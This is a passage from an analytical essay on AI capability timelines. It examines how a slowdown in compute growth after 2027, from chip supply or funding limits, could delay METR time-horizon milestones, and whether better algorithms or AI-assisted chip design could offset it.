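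A forecaster who is unsure which column is right shouldn't just use the middle one. If compute grows twofold and the three columns get equal weight, the average wait is nearly 20 months, compared with 18 in the middle column, because strong dependence on compute adds more time than weak dependence saves.

The timing of the slowdown also makes a large difference. If compute growth slowed only after six months, full proportionality would give 21 months instead of 27. A shortage that begins in 2028 might therefore have no effect on when AI reaches a one-month horizon but considerably delay a one-year horizon.

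The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is at the edge of what METR could measure reliably in May. If the true horizon were lower by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, reaching the target would take almost five months longer on trend, or nearly ten months longer if the doubling time had risen to eight months. Those errors are as large as some of the delays in the table.

### How timeline models treat compute after 2027

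Forecasters disagree more about when compute growth will slow, and how much that matters, than about whether it will. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, which ends in December 2027, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, much faster than the world's.

Later work from the same group seems to include a substantial slowdown. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate implied 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. A draft of the Europe 2031 forecast reports that the project's newer projection is 300 gigawatts. Europe 2031 extends this projection to about 370 gigawatts in 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25 times a year by then, mainly because EUV machines are in limited supply.

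These forecasts measure compute in gigawatts, which understates its growth because newer chips do more calculations with the same power. For instance, if computing power per watt grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, a 1.25-fold increase in gigawatts over a year would mean about 1.6 times as much computing power. A modeller who used 1.25 as the growth factor for training compute would overstate the slowdown.

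The lower compute forecast hasn't led the AI Futures Project to expect slower progress in the near term. The project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update shortened its timelines slightly more. A milestone in 2028 would come before most of the expected slowdown in compute, so these dates depend much more on recent AI progress than on chip supply in 2030.

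Other forecasters give different reasons for a slowdown, or don't expect one by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* forecasts that growth will continue, but lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the more credible reasons it might not. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. On that view, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

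A forecast needs to treat funding and chip supply as separate limits, even if both give the same growth rate for 2029. A profitable new AI model could quickly restore growth if funding is the limit and factories have spare capacity, but if factories are the limit, it would mostly raise chip prices for the next year or two.

### Could AI research relieve the shortage?

AI might help chip designers get more computing power from each wafer. The central case for supply assumes that computing power per wafer grows 1.35 times a year. If AI-assisted design raised that to 1.6 times, production of compute in 2029 would grow about 2.1 times instead of 1.8. But a leading-edge chip takes a year or longer to design and several months to make, so a design begun in early 2027 would add little compute before the second half of 2028, unless AI also shortened the design work.

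AI could eventually shorten construction as well. Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up building and AI systems might improve project designs, but calls both ideas very speculative. Neither would help much with fabs that must be running by 2030 unless it came soon.

Better algorithms could help sooner, because they work on chips that developers already have. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5x a year, with a range of roughly 2x to 37x. If a developer's compute growth slowed from 2.3x to 1.8x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 4.5x a year to make up the difference. That is only 20% faster on a logarithmic scale, which seems achievable if AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by as much as METR thinks.

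In Whitfill and colleagues' model, having less compute for experiments would slow the improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3.5 a year to about 2.4, which would make the effect of the chip shortage worse. A forecaster who expects better software to relieve the shortage is therefore assuming that software progress doesn't depend much on compute.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once AI can automate AI research, software efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress. But that rate includes growth in physical compute, so to match it, developers with few new chips would need software to improve much faster than it has recently.
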